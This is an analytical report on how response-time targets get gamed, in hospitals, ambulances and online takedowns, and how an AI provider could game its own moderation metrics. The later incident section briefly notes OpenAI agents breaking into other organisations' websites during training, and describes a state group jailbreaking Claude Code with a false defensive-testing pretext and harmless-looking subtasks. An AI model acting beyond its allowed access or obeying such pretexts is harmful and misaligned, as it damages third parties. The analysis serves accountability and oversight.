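Medicare's National Quality Forum filing makes exclusions for documented delays look rarer than they were. It gives the rate as 0.9%, but this is a percentage of all 143,732 heart attack patients in the data for early 2010. Most of them were never candidates for the measure because they had no STEMI or came from another facility. The 0.9% is about 1,300 people, and the measure counted 14,428, so hospitals left out about one in twelve of the patients who would otherwise have counted. Counting them as late lowers the reported 90% for that quarter to about 83%.

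The agency wrote that the trends did "not suggest obvious gaming of the measure" and that use of the exclusion wasn't increasing. If it was right about the trend, most of the rise since 2005 must have come in the earlier years.

The full set of exclusions had a larger effect, at least in Massachusetts. The American College of Cardiology's *Reporting Trends and Outcomes in ST-Segment–Elevation Myocardial Infarction* summarises a study by James McCabe and colleagues of all 1,548 primary PCI cases at three hospitals there between 2005 and 2011. The hospitals left 13.9% of cases out of their Medicare figures in 2005 and 36.7% in the first nine months of 2011. The most common reason, in almost a third of the excluded cases, was an unclear diagnosis, such as a first electrocardiogram that didn't show the STEMI pattern.

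In 2011 these hospitals met the target for 95% of the patients they reported and 61% of those they left out. Their rate for all patients was about 83%, 12 points below the published figure. Three hospitals in one state can't represent the country, and two of them, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, are famous teaching hospitals that may see unusually complicated cases.

At some hospitals, the published figure covered a small share of patients. Khot and colleagues mention a series in which the measure included only 13% of STEMI patients. It excluded the rest because they had come from another hospital, had their heart attack while already in hospital for something else, or had an unclear first electrocardiogram.

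The American College of Cardiology's *Is Door-to-Balloon Time a Misleading Metric?* (2015) also argues that times across the whole population may not have improved as much as the reported ones. The College's campaign had helped to popularise the target. By the time the article appeared, Medicare had decided to keep publishing the measure but stop using it to calculate payments.

### What counts as an unavoidable delay

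A rule that excuses unavoidable delays works only if people agree on which delays are unavoidable. The same three Massachusetts hospitals also sent their data to a national registry with its own category for patient-related delays. *Defining Unavoidable Delays in Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (McCabe, Kennedy and Yeh, 2014) compared how the two systems handled the same 456 patients from 2009 to 2011.

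| | Excluded by Medicare's rules | Counted by Medicare's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Registry: patient-related delay | 40 | 16 |
| Registry: no such delay | 88 | 312 |

Medicare's rules removed 128 patients, while the registry listed only 56 with an unavoidable delay. The two systems classified 77% of patients the same way, but they would have agreed on about 67% by chance, because both put most patients in the ordinary group. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means complete agreement.

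Some mismatches are legitimate, because Medicare excluded patients for reasons unrelated to delay, such as being in a clinical trial. Some of the 16 patients in the top right cell may also have stayed in the Medicare measure because the hospital treated them on time. Still, a hospital that improved its Medicare score could have quite different results in the registry.

Medicare's auditors also often disagreed with hospitals about the reason for delay. They re-read a sample of hospital records from the third quarter of 2009 and agreed with the hospital's entry for that reason in only 63.4% of cases, compared with 89.8% for arrival time. They agreed on the time of the PCI, which ends the measured interval, in only 74.3% of cases, although a mismatch could be as small as one minute.

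Cotoni, Roe and colleagues (2014), in *Frequency of Nonsystem Delays in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Patients*, studied 43,909 patients at 294 hospitals from 2007 to early 2011. The typical hospital attributed delays to 9.2% of its patients, but the rate ranged from 0% to 68% across hospitals. The researchers sorted the hospitals into three groups by exclusion rate and calculated their results with and without the excluded patients.

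| Hospital's exclusion rate | On time, all patients | On time, after exclusions | Hospitals treating 90% on time, all patients | Hospitals treating 90% on time, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.1% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 28% | 37% |
| 7.1% to 11.2% | 82.9% | 86.3% | 17.7% | 37.5% |
| Over 11.2% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 14% | 52% |

When every patient was counted, the hospitals that excluded the most patients were slightly slower than the rest. After the exclusions, they appeared to be the fastest, and more than half of them met a 90% standard that only one in seven would otherwise have met. A patient choosing a hospital from the published scores would have been directed towards the slightly slower ones.

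The exclusions changed the median by no more than two minutes in each group, but removing a few very late patients can push a hospital over a threshold. The fall in the national median is therefore better evidence of faster treatment than the rise in the share treated within 90 minutes. The Joint Commission had advised hospitals to read the percentage and the median together.

### The sickest patients

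Even if every hospital had applied the rules the same way, the published figure would have excluded many of the patients most likely to die. In Swaminathan's study, 15.1% of patients with a patient-related delay died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. Patients with such delays made up about a seventh of all patients and, based on those rates, about half of the deaths.

| Reason for delay | Share of these delays | Deaths in hospital |
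|---|---|---|
| Heart stopped or patient needed a breathing tube | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Other | 31% | 5.9% |
| Difficulty getting through the blockage | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Difficulty getting the catheter into a blood vessel | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Delay in getting consent | 4.4% | 9.4% |

The delay caused only some of these deaths, and perhaps few. Patients whose hearts had stopped had the shortest median time of any group in the table, at 84 minutes, and by far the highest death rate. Patients who were slow to consent waited a median of 100 minutes and died at a third of that rate.

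In the registry that Lee and colleagues used, the share of patients with such delays rose from 19% in 2018 to 24% in 2021. In their own data, 15.4% of these patients died, compared with 2.7% of the rest. The standard performance figures exclude patients with such delays, so they left out nearly two thirds of the deaths. Lee and colleagues object to the exclusion because patients in shock, who are common in this group, often gain most from quick treatment. A hospital that wanted a better score would have little reason to treat the excluded patients faster.

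Hospitals can treat these patients quickly. At St. Francis Hospital in Indianapolis, Khot and colleagues introduced one procedure for every patient who needed emergency PCI, whether or not the official measure counted them. A doctor called in the catheter team with a single page. Nurses already in the building took the patient straight to the catheter room and got it ready if the team was still on its way. Between September 2005 and December 2008, the hospital treated 526 such patients with a median time of 68 minutes. The median was 68 minutes for patients in shock and 71 for those whose heart or breathing had stopped, slightly longer than the 62.5 minutes for STEMI patients who arrived through the hospital's own emergency department.

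So a good part of the delay that hospitals blame on the patient's condition may come from how they organise care. (The evidence on survival is weaker. Heart damage fell compared with 60 patients treated before the change, but deaths did not, and 60 patients are too few to reveal anything but a huge difference.)

### Gaming or honest classification

A hospital might have a high exclusion rate because it receives sicker patients, because its clerks interpret the exclusion rules generously, or because its staff search the notes for an excuse each time they miss the target. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the Massachusetts study warns that hospitals could easily use subjective criteria to exclude their failures along with the difficult cases. The published data can't show how often this happened, but they are evidence against the most cynical explanation, that staff looked for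 an excuse after every miss.

The excluded patients died at a higher rate than ordinary patients, which would not be expected if hospitals had mostly been excusing ordinary patients. Even when the reason for delay was recorded as "other", the vaguest option on the form, the death rate was more than twice that of patients without a delay. Lee and colleagues set aside every patient whose delay came from a stopped heart, a breathing tube or a mechanical heart pump, and adjusted for how ill the remaining patients were. Those with a delay still had 1.65 times the odds of dying compared with those without one.

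In the 2009–2011 data, hospitals also treated 47% of the patients with recorded patient-related delays on time, so they had no need to excuse those cases. Between that study and Lee's, the excluded share grew from about 15% to 24%, while the death rate among excluded patients stayed at about 15%. If hospitals had padded the group with healthier patients, that rate should have fallen. However, the two studies used different registries, and the sicker patients of the pandemic years could have hidden some padding.

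The best evidence for gaming is how much exclusion rates varied between hospitals. In Lee's data they ranged from 0% to 100%, and the researchers thought chance and differences between patients were unlikely to explain this. The extremes may come from hospitals with very few cases, and the middle half of hospitals had rates between 17% and 28%. But in a sample of what hospitals had written under "other", the researchers found very different ideas of what counted. Need for protective equipment, an obvious reason during the pandemic, came up for only 7% of patients.

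Inconsistent clerks could produce variation like that without intending to deceive. To test for intent, outside reviewers could read the medical notes with all the times removed and judge which patients had an unavoidable delay. If the hospital had found unavoidable delays for many more of the patients treated late than the reviewers did, but not for many more of those treated on time, it was probably looking for excuses.

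Lee and colleagues found that hospitals with the best scores reported more patient-related delays than those with worse scores. These hospitals were also faster when the researchers counted all patients and when they counted only the delayed ones, so their good scores didn't just reflect how they recorded delays. They may receive more of the sickest patients because they are good at treating them.

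Medicare's agency later removed most of the discretion. The electronic version of the measure, described in CMS's *Primary PCI Received Within 90 Minutes of Hospital Arrival*, accepts only four reasons for a late PCI: the patient's heart or breathing stopped, or staff had to insert a breathing tube, a balloon pump or another device to support the heart. Software can find each of these in the patient's record. But a hospital now fails the measure when a patient spends an hour deciding whether to consent. The argument over reasons also continues. In ONC's *Documented Reason for Not Performing PCI*, on a help site of the federal office for health technology, someone requests a list of the reasons that Medicare's 2026 emergency department measure accepts.

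Doctors could also improve the figures by changing the treatment instead of the record. The cardiologists Cindy Grines and Theodore Schreiber raised the possibility that some would give sicker patients clot-dissolving drugs instead of PCI, which would remove those patients from the measure. This would be worse than a false entry in the notes, because the patient might get an inferior treatment.

### Calling the team for nothing

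Grines and Schreiber also worried that doctors in a hurry would misdiagnose patients. If an emergency doctor calls in the catheter team for a patient whose arteries turn out to be open, the patient doesn't have PCI, so door-to-balloon time doesn't include the case. The patient may still have had a catheter threaded to the heart, with a small risk of bleeding or worse, and several staff may have been woken to come in.

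Most estimates of the false activation rate for cardiac catheterization laboratories fall between 10% and 20%. In *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2011), cardiologists reviewed 117 calls by emergency doctors in South Korea and judged 89.8% of them appropriate. *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform* reports a false activation rate of about 10% at one hospital, and *Risk score to predict false-positive ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* reports 16.3% across two hospitals.

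These rates also depend on which patients are excluded. At the larger of the two hospitals in the risk score study, staff started the emergency procedure for 948 patients because of their electrocardiograms, but 331 of those electrocardiograms didn't meet the formal criteria. The researchers left these patients out before calculating the rate, and including them would probably have raised the rate a good deal.

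The rate of unnecessary calls is higher when a useful call is defined more strictly. Of the 2,035 patients in *Peculiarities and Consequences of Different Angiographic Patterns of STEMI Patients* for whom a hospital called the team, 20% had their arteries examined but received no balloon or stent. Some of them had still had a heart attack, for example because the clot had broken up and moved downstream. The cloud platform study didn't count patients as false alarms if their electrocardiogram justified an urgent examination, whatever the doctors then found.

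We can't tell from these rates how many unneeded calls the 90-minute target caused, because hospitals made some before there was a target. The time saved may well justify the unneeded calls. If one call in ten is unneeded, and letting emergency doctors call the team saves the 8 minutes that the Yale survey suggested, nine patients together save 72 minutes for each unneeded call. But if a hospital publishes only its treatment times, readers can't tell how many unneeded calls it made. Wrongful bans are the equivalent at an AI company, and response times don't show those either.

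### How an AI provider could improve its figures

Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet have a headline signal-to-action time. The cases below are invented examples of how a provider could manipulate one.

The simplest way to report a shorter response time would be to start the clock later. Suppose a detector flags an account at 9 am on Monday. A reviewer opens the file on Friday, confirms at 3 pm that the user is committing fraud, and closes the account 20 minutes later. The signal-to-action time is more than four days, but if the provider starts the clock at confirmation, it can report 20 minutes. That figure would stay the same even if the provider dismissed half its reviewers and let flags wait for two weeks.

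A provider could defend starting the clock later on the grounds that many flags are false alarms and it doesn't know about misuse until someone has checked. Khot and colleagues did something similar for patients whose first electrocardiogram looked normal, starting the clock at the later electrocardiogram that led a doctor to call the team. That seems fair, because nobody could have seen a STEMI on the first trace. But the provider had a flag on the fraudster's account on Monday that nobody read.

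Reclassifying cases would work much as it did in hospitals. Say a provider handles 200 serious cases in a quarter and restricts the account within 24 hours in 150 of them, or 75%. It then creates an exclusion for "complex investigations", which staff can apply after the deadline. If they apply it to 30 of the 50 late cases, the published figure becomes 150 out of 170, or 88%, although the provider restricted no account any sooner.

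Excluding some of those 30 cases might be justified. Closing one account in a fraud ring can warn the others, so investigators may have a good reason to wait. Outsiders who saw only the 88% figure couldn't tell these cases from neglected ones. Staff could also close a difficult case as "no violation" and open a new one when the next flag arrives, so that the response time is measured from the later flag. McCabe could check one set of hospital figures against another because two organisations had classified the same patients, but an AI provider's own log may be the only record of a flag.

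Hospitals had no equivalent of the third method because they can't add thousands of easy heart attacks to their caseload, whereas an AI provider can add almost any number of easy bans. In this example, software bans obvious spam accounts about a minute after the first signal, and people review all other cases. The reviewed cases are spread evenly between the shortest and longest times shown.

| | March | April |
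|---|---|---|
| Automatic bans, about 1 minute each | 400 | 9,400 |
| Bans after human review | 600 | 600 |
| Time taken by reviewed cases | 10 to 50 hours | 15 to 75 hours |
| **Median for all bans** | **17 hours** | **1 minute** |
| Mean for all bans | 18 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Share of all bans within 24 hours | 61% | 95% |
| 90th percentile for all bans | 43 hours | 1 minute |
| Median for reviewed cases only | 30 hours | 45 hours |

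Every reviewed case, meaning one that might involve hacking or a planned attack, took 50% longer in April than in March. All four figures for the full set of bans still improved sharply. Among the usual summary statistics, only one as extreme as the 99th percentile would have shown the slowdown, rising from 49 hours to 65.

A provider could report April's figures without intending to mislead anyone, because a spammer had opened 9,000 accounts. If automatic bans made up most of the jump in Anthropic's total bans in early 2026, the median time for all its bans could have fallen to minutes or seconds even if the company's investigators had become slower.

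## Response targets in emergency departments, ambulances and online platforms

Doctors know roughly how fast the damage from a heart attack spreads, which is unusual among emergencies. Other services have set deadlines knowing much less about how much harm a delay does, and AI providers are closer to that position. The best evidence comes from England's emergency departments, where three economists used the same records to measure both gaming of the targets and deaths.

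### Four hours in an emergency department

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% of patients at first and has been 95% since November 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who stayed more than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

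Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They couldn't compare deaths before and after the four-hour target was introduced, because nobody had systematically collected waiting times before 2004. They also couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target, because it covered the whole country. But their data showed a very large spike in the number of patients who left just before four hours, which doesn't appear in records from a big American hospital.

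Economists call this bunching, and can use it to estimate what would have happened without the deadline. Gruber and his colleagues set aside patients who left between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes, fitted a smooth curve to the remaining departures, and used it to fill the gap. They chose the end of the gap so that the number of extra departures before four hours matched the number missing afterwards. They then estimated the deadline's effect on waiting times from the difference between the curve and the actual departures.

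The target's effect on deaths was harder to estimate, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If a hospital hurries some of them out in the fourth hour, the death rate among patients who leave in that hour will rise even if the hurry harms nobody. The economists therefore calculated the death rate they would expect from the new mix of patients alone, and compared it with the actual rate.

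Suppose 70 of every 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then anyway, and 2% of them die within 30 days. The other 30 would have stayed longer without the target, and 5% of patients like them die. If the target doesn't change anyone's risk of dying, 2.9% of the whole group should die. If only 2.5% do, the target has cut deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The inputs are invented, but the reduction matches the one the economists found.

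| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, affected patients | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Patients admitted to a ward | up 4.6 percentage points (12%) |
| Tests per patient | up 0.1 (5%) |
| Cost of care over 30 days | up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | down 0.4 percentage points (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | down 3% |

The 21 minutes is an average over everyone in the gap. Patients who left before four hours instead of after saved 59 minutes on average.

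The extra admissions look like gaming. Moving a patient to a ward ends the measured wait, and about three quarters of the extra patients would otherwise have gone home. They had no measurable increase in procedures or time in hospital, so the economists concluded that most of these admissions were made only to meet the target. The government still paid for them. Even so, the cost was about $43,000 for each year of life saved, if the benefit lasted only a year, which is close to the most that British health officials usually consider worth paying.

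Gruber and colleagues tested whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions explained the fall in deaths. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the target shortened waits most for the most serious ones but didn't raise admissions more for them than for others. Deaths also fell most in those groups. The researchers then compared busy and quiet days. When the wards were full, hospitals couldn't admit as many extra patients, but waits and deaths still fell under the target by about as much as usual. Both results favour shorter waits as the explanation, though the economists conceded in an article for VoxEU that these comparisons don't prove cause and effect.

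The method assumes that hospitals didn't choose healthier patients to hurry. The hurried patients were about as old as the others and as likely to have come by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the study understate the benefit. A bigger worry is that hurrying some patients delayed others. Doctors did take time from new arrivals when other patients were close to four hours, but the economists detected this only for new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours. Those patients fall inside the gap, so the estimates should include most of the harm to them.

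The study's estimates also exclude the effects of the staff hospitals hired and the computer systems they bought to meet the target, because it holds these constant. It measures the effect of the deadline on hospitals already organised around it, which may differ from the effect of introducing the target in 2004.

Earlier research was less favourable. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review that found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes. A study of a few hospitals could easily miss a reduction of 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, so the review doesn't rule out the economists' result. Critics also complain of drawbacks that death counts don't measure. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, one study found that trainees were getting less practice in skills such as complex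 stitching, because departments saved time by sending patients who needed such treatment to other specialists.

These objections are fair, but the study is still the strongest evidence that a target can save lives even when people game it at the margin.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

The four countries of the UK adopted the same target for ambulances, but only England publicly shamed the services that missed it. Ambulances had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. From 2002 to 2005 the English government included the target in an annual star rating. A service with no stars was labelled as failing, and its chief executive could be sacked.

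Bevan and Hamblin (2009) compared results across the four UK countries in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. In England, 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. The Welsh service kept missing the target, even after its government responded by lowering it to 65% and then to 60%. Scotland and Northern Ireland reached fewer than 60% of the most urgent calls in time. The ratings ignored less urgent calls, and the number of these that English services reached within 8 minutes barely changed.

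Some of the reported improvement in England was false. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. At some ambulance services, the number jumped at 8 minutes and dropped immediately afterwards. Government inspectors used the calls that took between 7 and 8 minutes to predict how many should have taken between 8 and 9, and often found far fewer than predicted. They concluded that about a third of English services had "corrected" late times to bring them under the limit.

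The inspectors also estimated that corrections raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%. Reported performance had risen by up to 20%, so the largest gains were probably mostly real.

A spike at the limit is therefore a reason to check the records, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed them. Gruber and colleagues looked for made-up times in the emergency departments by checking whether some final digits came up too often, and judged that less than 1% of records were wrong. Most of the patients in that spike really had left just before four hours.

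Inconsistent definitions of a category A call were a bigger problem than the corrected times. Each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls put in category A varied fivefold between services. A service could raise its score by upgrading calls from people who lived near the ambulance station, or by downgrading a call after the ambulance arrived late. Staff at many services alleged something like this, though the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

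In 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 ambulance services had recorded times inaccurately, and that some had reclassified calls after the job was over. Control room staff at the Wiltshire service changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders about three years earlier.

The two targets also conflicted. The four-hour clock started when a patient entered the emergency department, so some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of treating them in time. This improved the hospitals' figures but delayed the ambulances from leaving for their next calls.

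It is less certain whether the faster ambulances saved lives. Officials had said that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 a year. A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland gives this some support. About 6% of the patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if ambulances had reached them within 8 minutes, and 10% if within 5. But the star ratings didn't include survival. Bevan and Hamblin suggested publishing how often crews got a patient's heart beating again. If response times improved and that figure didn't, there would be reason to examine the times.

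### Deadlines for removing online content

Governments have also set deadlines for online platforms, which resemble AI providers more than hospitals do. Under all three laws in this table, the deadline is counted from when someone tells the platform about the content.

| Law | Time allowed | Clock start |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act, 2017 | 24 hours if obviously illegal, usually 7 days otherwise | A complaint |
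| EU regulation on terrorist content, applied since 2022 | 1 hour | An order from a national authority |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | 48 hours | A valid request from the person in an intimate image |

The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced the German deadline with a looser duty to act in a timely manner. The 48-hour deadline has applied to American platforms since May 2026 and covers AI-generated images as well as real ones.

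How much a deadline helps depends on how fast the content spreads. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models harmful posts much as epidemiologists model infections. In the model, each harmful post directly prompts an average of *n* more, which prompt others in turn. If *n* is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − *n*) posts, including the original.

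A post's half-life is the time it takes to prompt half of its direct follow-ups. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube.

Now suppose that moderators delete every harmful post a fixed time after it appears. Each post then prompts only *m* others before it disappears, and the share of harmful posts avoided is

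(*n* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

The researchers applied this to two political hashtags on Twitter in late 2022. For #climatescam, *n* was typically 0.75, so the average chain had four posts, and the half-life was about 7.5 minutes. Even with such a short half-life, deleting a post after 24 hours shortens the chain in the model, because a few people respond very late. About 14% of the follow-ups would come after the first day. Removing those reduces *n* to about 0.65 and shortens the average chain by 29%, from 4 posts to 2.8.

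For #americafirst, *n* was 0.44 and the half-life was 14 minutes. Removal after 24 hours avoided only 13% of the harmful posts because the chains were short, leaving fewer later posts to prevent. The 24-hour figures below are from Schneider and Rizoiu, and the others come from putting the EU and US time limits into their formula.

| Time from posting to removal | Harmful posts avoided, #climatescam | Harmful posts avoided, #americafirst |
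|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |

Cutting the deadline from 48 hours to 24 achieves almost nothing for posts that spread this fast. Cutting it to an hour achieves much more, but at least half of the harmful posts still appear. On YouTube, where the half-life is more than a week, all three deadlines would be short enough to prevent most of the spread.

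The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. People used these hashtags for controversial opinions, most of them presumably legal, and illegal material may spread differently. The model also assumes that moderators find every harmful follow-up. It measures time from when the post appears, whereas the deadlines in all three laws run from a complaint, a request or an order.

That last difference turns out to be very large. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the database of moderation decisions that platforms must file under the Digital Services Act. For content that platforms removed as illegal in 2024, they estimated the average time from posting to removal:

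| Platform | Average time online |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

Most of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, and YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days. Platforms classify over 99% of their removals as breaches of their own rules rather than of the law, so these cases are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

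Yet the same platforms mostly reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action. In 2022 they told the German and Austrian authorities that they had removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. Both sets of figures can be right if most of the delay comes before anyone notifies the platform, in which case a platform could meet a 24-hour deadline every time and still leave illegal posts up for a month.

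Truong and colleagues then simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts. If illegal posts stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal cut views of them by at least 95%. With an average of one day, the reduction was about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made no real difference. The 60% is much higher than the 13% to 29% in the Twitter model because the models make different assumptions about how posts spread and when moderators remove them. In both, most of the benefit comes from acting early, but neither is precise enough to justify a particular number of hours.

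Tight deadlines may also make platforms delete legal posts, because a fine is worse for them than a wrongful deletion. In 2020, France's constitutional court struck down a law with a 24-hour removal deadline, partly because it left no time to wait for a judge's decision.

There is weak evidence of over-removal. Truong and colleagues reproduce figures from the Future of Free Speech project, which tracked comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in the summer of 2023. About 99% of the missing comments in Germany were legal, compared with 95% in Sweden and 88% to 92% in France. Of the three countries, only Germany had a 24-hour law at the time. But the missing comments include some that users deleted themselves, and platforms may remove legal comments, such as spam, under their own rules.

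The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied harm outside the platforms by comparing German towns before and after the 2017 law. Attacks on refugees fell more in towns where the far-right AfD party had a larger following on Facebook. The law probably did some good, but it also introduced large fines and a formal complaints process, so the fall in attacks can't be attributed to the 24-hour limit alone.

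### When a deadline reduces harm

A deadline can prevent harm only if waiting causes that harm. In the emergency departments, deaths fell most among patients with dangerous conditions. The eight-minute ambulance target was based on the needs of people in cardiac arrest, whose cases make up less than 5% of ambulance work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*.

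Wales later dropped the target for all but the most obviously life-threatening calls. The BBC's *How scrapping targets could help ambulances* gives stroke as an example. Stroke patients most need to reach a properly equipped stroke unit within an hour, and it makes little difference whether the crew arrives after 8 minutes or 12. England also replaced its target in 2017, with standards based on each patient's clinical needs.

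The organisation must also be able to shorten the delay. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that English hospitals last met the four-hour target over a full year in 2013–14, and that in 2025–26 they met it for only 74.9% of visits. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of hospital doctors rose by 34% and nurses by 23%, but waiting times improved only modestly. A large part of the problem was that emergency departments couldn't move patients to wards, because 92% of hospital beds were full and many patients well enough to leave had nowhere to go. An AI provider could have a similar problem if it hired more people to read flags but still needed one overworked lawyer to approve each ban.

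The required percentage also matters, because it determines whether a hospital can meet the target while its sickest patients wait longer than four hours. About 15 in every 100 emergency visits end in admission, and these patients are usually the sickest. To reach 95%, a hospital has to admit at least 10 of those 15 within four hours. But the health service has had easier interim targets since 2023. The target for March 2025 and March 2026 was 78%, which a hospital could meet even if all 15 waited longer than four hours.

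Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025), in *Capital Incentive Schemes*, a report for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, warn that a target this low encourages hospitals to hurry patients with minor problems through. Waits of 12 hours or more have risen from about 3% of visits before the pandemic to about 10%. Much of that rise is probably due to the shortage of beds rather than the lower target.

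Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of over 5 million patients in England that linked delays of 6 to 8 hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed. The link may be partly due to sicker patients waiting longer, as with heart attacks.

The interim targets up to 2026 also applied only to March, when waits are usually shorter than in winter. In 2025 the health service offered hospitals extra money for their results that month. One hospital group raised its share of patients seen within four hours from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, but its share then fell more than that of any other group that had climbed into the top ten. Most groups changed little, and Boothman and colleagues think the national improvement may have been normal variation. Some groups could also count patients from nearby minor injury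 centres, which raised their scores without any change in the main emergency department.

The health service offered £80 million in a similar scheme in March 2026. RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) reports that the national figure reached 77.1%, the best since summer 2021 but still short of 78%.

Despite this, the College has not turned against the four-hour target. Adrian Boyle, one of the report's three authors, argued for keeping it in a 2017 debate because he saw no realistic alternative (Medical Xpress, *Should we scrap the target of a maximum 4-hour wait*, 2017). He and his co-authors want any future prizes to be based on quarterly and annual results instead of monthly ones. They would also make prizes for four-hour results depend on 12-hour waits, and disqualify any hospital where a patient had waited 24 hours.

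## Where the time went in recent AI incidents

A provider that closes accounts quickly can still fail to prevent harm if the important delay is at another stage. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public dates to show roughly where the time went. In two, people misused a company's model. In the other three, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into or took over other organisations' websites during training or testing. Those three involved no customer account to close, so OpenAI had to stop its own runs.

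### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an education assistant at a nearby secondary school. The attack injured another 27 people, according to a Korean lawyer's column, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*.

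The plaintiffs suing OpenAI are still asking for the chat logs. Without them, outsiders can't tell when the violent chats began or how long the account stayed open after the first flag. If OpenAI took a week to close the account, closing it within a minute would have moved the ban from eight months before the attack to eight months and a week before. The case would probably have looked like a success if judged by a published signal-to-action time.

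OpenAI did not refer the case to the police. It says the chats justified a ban but didn't reach its higher internal threshold for a referral. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes that threshold, which is met when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

When a referral requires an "imminent" threat, early detection can make a referral less likely, because the sooner a provider notices that someone is planning violence, the further away the attack is likely to be. A strict reading of "imminent" could rule out a referral in June for an attack the following February, however quickly a reviewer opened the file.

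OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible enough to cover a user who poses a risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community in April for not telling the police, and the company has since reported more than 200 referrals in one quarter.

OpenAI aims to revoke access "immediately" once it decides to ban a user. That target doesn't limit how long a flag waits for a reviewer or how long the company takes to decide whether to call the police.

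Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more followed on 2 September, including claims by students and staff for psychological harm. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. No court has tested any of these claims.

British Columbia's central allegation is that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders declined. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the claim relies on a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that a therapist may have a duty to protect someone a patient has threatened. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. OpenAI hadn't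 yet answered the substance of any of the suits when Sharma wrote, and it argues that they should be heard in British Columbia.

Two of the other claims would make the timing of the ban more important. The province alleges that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had already banned. If so, the June ban didn't end the user's access. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT, especially the GPT-4o model, accepted and reinforced the user's violent thinking. If they are right, every extra day of access could have done some harm, both before the ban and after any return.

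Even then, the police could probably have done more with eight months' warning than OpenAI could have done by banning the account a few days sooner. It is unproven that they would have prevented the attack. That depends partly on how specific the chats were, since a vague report might have led to only one visit.

The Korean column also points out that a company may end up with more legal responsibility if it screens its users' chats than if it doesn't. If courts punish companies for late referrals but not for lacking detectors, a company could reduce its legal risk by detecting less.

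### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers had told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. They got into a few of the targets.

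Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detection.

It didn't publish the date the campaign began, so onset-to-action time is unknown. It also didn't publish how long each account stayed open, so signal-to-action time could be anything from almost nothing for the first account to about ten days for the last.

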